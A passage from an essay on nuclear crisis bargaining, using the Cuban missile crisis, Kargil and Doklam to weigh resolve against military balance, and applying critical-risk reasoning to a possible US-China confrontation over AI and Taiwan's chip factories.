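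The disagreement may arise partly because nuclear crises differ too much to average together. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts them by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. The balance of resolve matters most when leaders have little control over escalation but also little to gain by firing first, as in the Cuban missile crisis. In the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam, a disputed area near Bhutan, hundreds of troops faced each other but neither government feared nuclear war, and the outcome fitted India's local military advantage. States enter safe crises like this more readily, so the datasets are full of crises that provide little evidence about brinkmanship.

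The Kargil War of 1999 shows that the more determined side can lose. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, the balance of resolve probably favored Pakistan, which had started the fighting and was more willing to take risks. But India was winning on the ground without widening the war, and Pakistan withdrew.

A crisis over AI could become what the article calls a "firestorm", the most dangerous kind of nuclear crisis. If leaders thought AI was about to make their nuclear forces vulnerable, they would have a reason to fire first. If machines were also directing much of the fighting, leaders might have little control. The article predicts that the nuclear balance would matter more than resolve in a firestorm, which would favor the United States over China. Its example of a firestorm is a possible war between the United States and North Korea, so no past case tests this prediction.

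A post from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observes that conclusions about brinkmanship rest on just a few crises. Suppose there were six, and the side with more at stake won five. If each outcome were a coin flip, that side would still win at least five about 11 percent of the time.

The problem is worse because resolve is hidden. Historians often infer from a state's victory that it cared more, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. By Powell's argument, when one side is clearly more resolute, the other doesn't start a crisis, so the cases in which resolve worked best left no crisis to study.

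### Misjudging the other side's limit

Suppose the leader in AI has a critical risk of 40 percent and the laggard has one of 50 percent, but each believes the other will quit at 20 percent. Both keep escalating, and the total risk of war reaches 25 percent. The leader would have conceded at the start if it had known the laggard's critical risk.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a game in which the danger of nuclear war rises each day and neither side knows how much the other fears it. In the model, leaders who fear war most concede early. If the crisis continues, the leaders who remain are more stubborn and face a higher risk each day.

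Khrushchev had expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place. By the time Kennedy announced the blockade on October 22, the Soviet leadership had decided not to let the crisis lead to war, but the Americans didn't know that. Three days later, the Soviets were willing to remove the missiles if the US promised not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev then asked for more, apparently because the US Navy was enforcing the blockade gently and an American columnist had suggested trading the missiles for American ones in Turkey. He seems to have taken American restraint as a sign that he could get a better deal.

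Estimates of the risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis differed widely even within the American government. Kennedy put it at 20 percent on the day the blockade began and is said to have later put it between one in three and even odds. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst on one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1 and 1 percent, because they thought American superiority would force Khrushchev to give way. Ellsberg later decided the higher estimates were right, because his group hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control of events.

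If Kennedy believed his first estimate and went ahead anyway, the formula implies that he considered leaving the missiles in Cuba at least a fifth as bad as nuclear war. Those missiles did not threaten America's independence, so a president who thought a rival's AI did might accept at least as much risk of nuclear war.

Resolve over AI would be harder to judge than resolve over Cuba, because it depends on what leaders think a future system will do. Governments also have reasons to exaggerate their resolve. Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists ways to make a costly threat believable, including binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. A rival who knows these tactics may dismiss a sincere warning as one of them. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation unaware that secret cyberattacks had already compromised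 its systems, leaving both sides expecting to win.

War could also come from fear of being attacked. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) uses "critical risk" for the chance of an enemy attack at which a government would rather strike first. If a government values peace at 0, being struck first at −100 and striking first at −60, it prefers to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If both sides' weapons would survive an attack, striking first is no better than being struck first, so the government has no reason to strike first however likely it thinks an attack is.

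Ellsberg warned about weapons that are useful in a first strike but would not survive one, such as the fixed missiles the United States was considering for Europe. Such weapons give their owner a reason to strike early and the enemy a reason to strike even earlier. An AI system that ran in a few exposed data centers and tracked a rival's launchers would have the same flaw.

### Taiwan as a combined stake

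A crisis over Taiwan would give both China and the United States several reasons to stand firm. China regards the island as its own territory, and losing it for good could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The United States has long worried about keeping its allies' confidence and its military position in the Pacific. AI adds a newer stake, the island's advanced chip factories.

Suppose that without AI, China valued yielding over Taiwan at −35 and the United States at −15. With W = 0 and X = −100, their critical risks would be 35 and 15 percent, and both governments might recognize that China cared more. Now suppose AI makes yielding worse by 10 for China and by 25 for the United States, whose companies depend more on Taiwanese chips. The critical risks become 45 and 40 percent. Both sides would accept more risk than before, and neither could be sure which side would accept more. In Powell's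 theory, that uncertainty makes a crisis possible.

China could not count on capturing working chip factories in Taiwan, because a war could easily wreck them or cut them off from the foreign equipment and materials they need. China's main reason to fight might then be the island itself. But losing the factories would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, since American export controls already keep China from buying the best chips. A Chinese leader who feared an American breakthrough might therefore count the factories' destruction as a gain. New plants in Arizona would gradually reduce this danger by making the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

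Mixed motives would also make a settlement harder. A promise to keep selling chips would not satisfy a Chinese leader who wanted sovereignty over Taiwan, and a compromise over the island's status would not reassure an American president who feared losing the AI race. Each government might misread the other's aim. For example, Washington could mistake a blockade meant to pressure Taiwan's leaders for an attempt to cripple American AI.

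AI programs could become targets even if nobody had gone to war over them. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its armed forces. The war would then reach data centers on the American and Chinese mainlands, and each government would be defending its homeland as well as its position in Asia.
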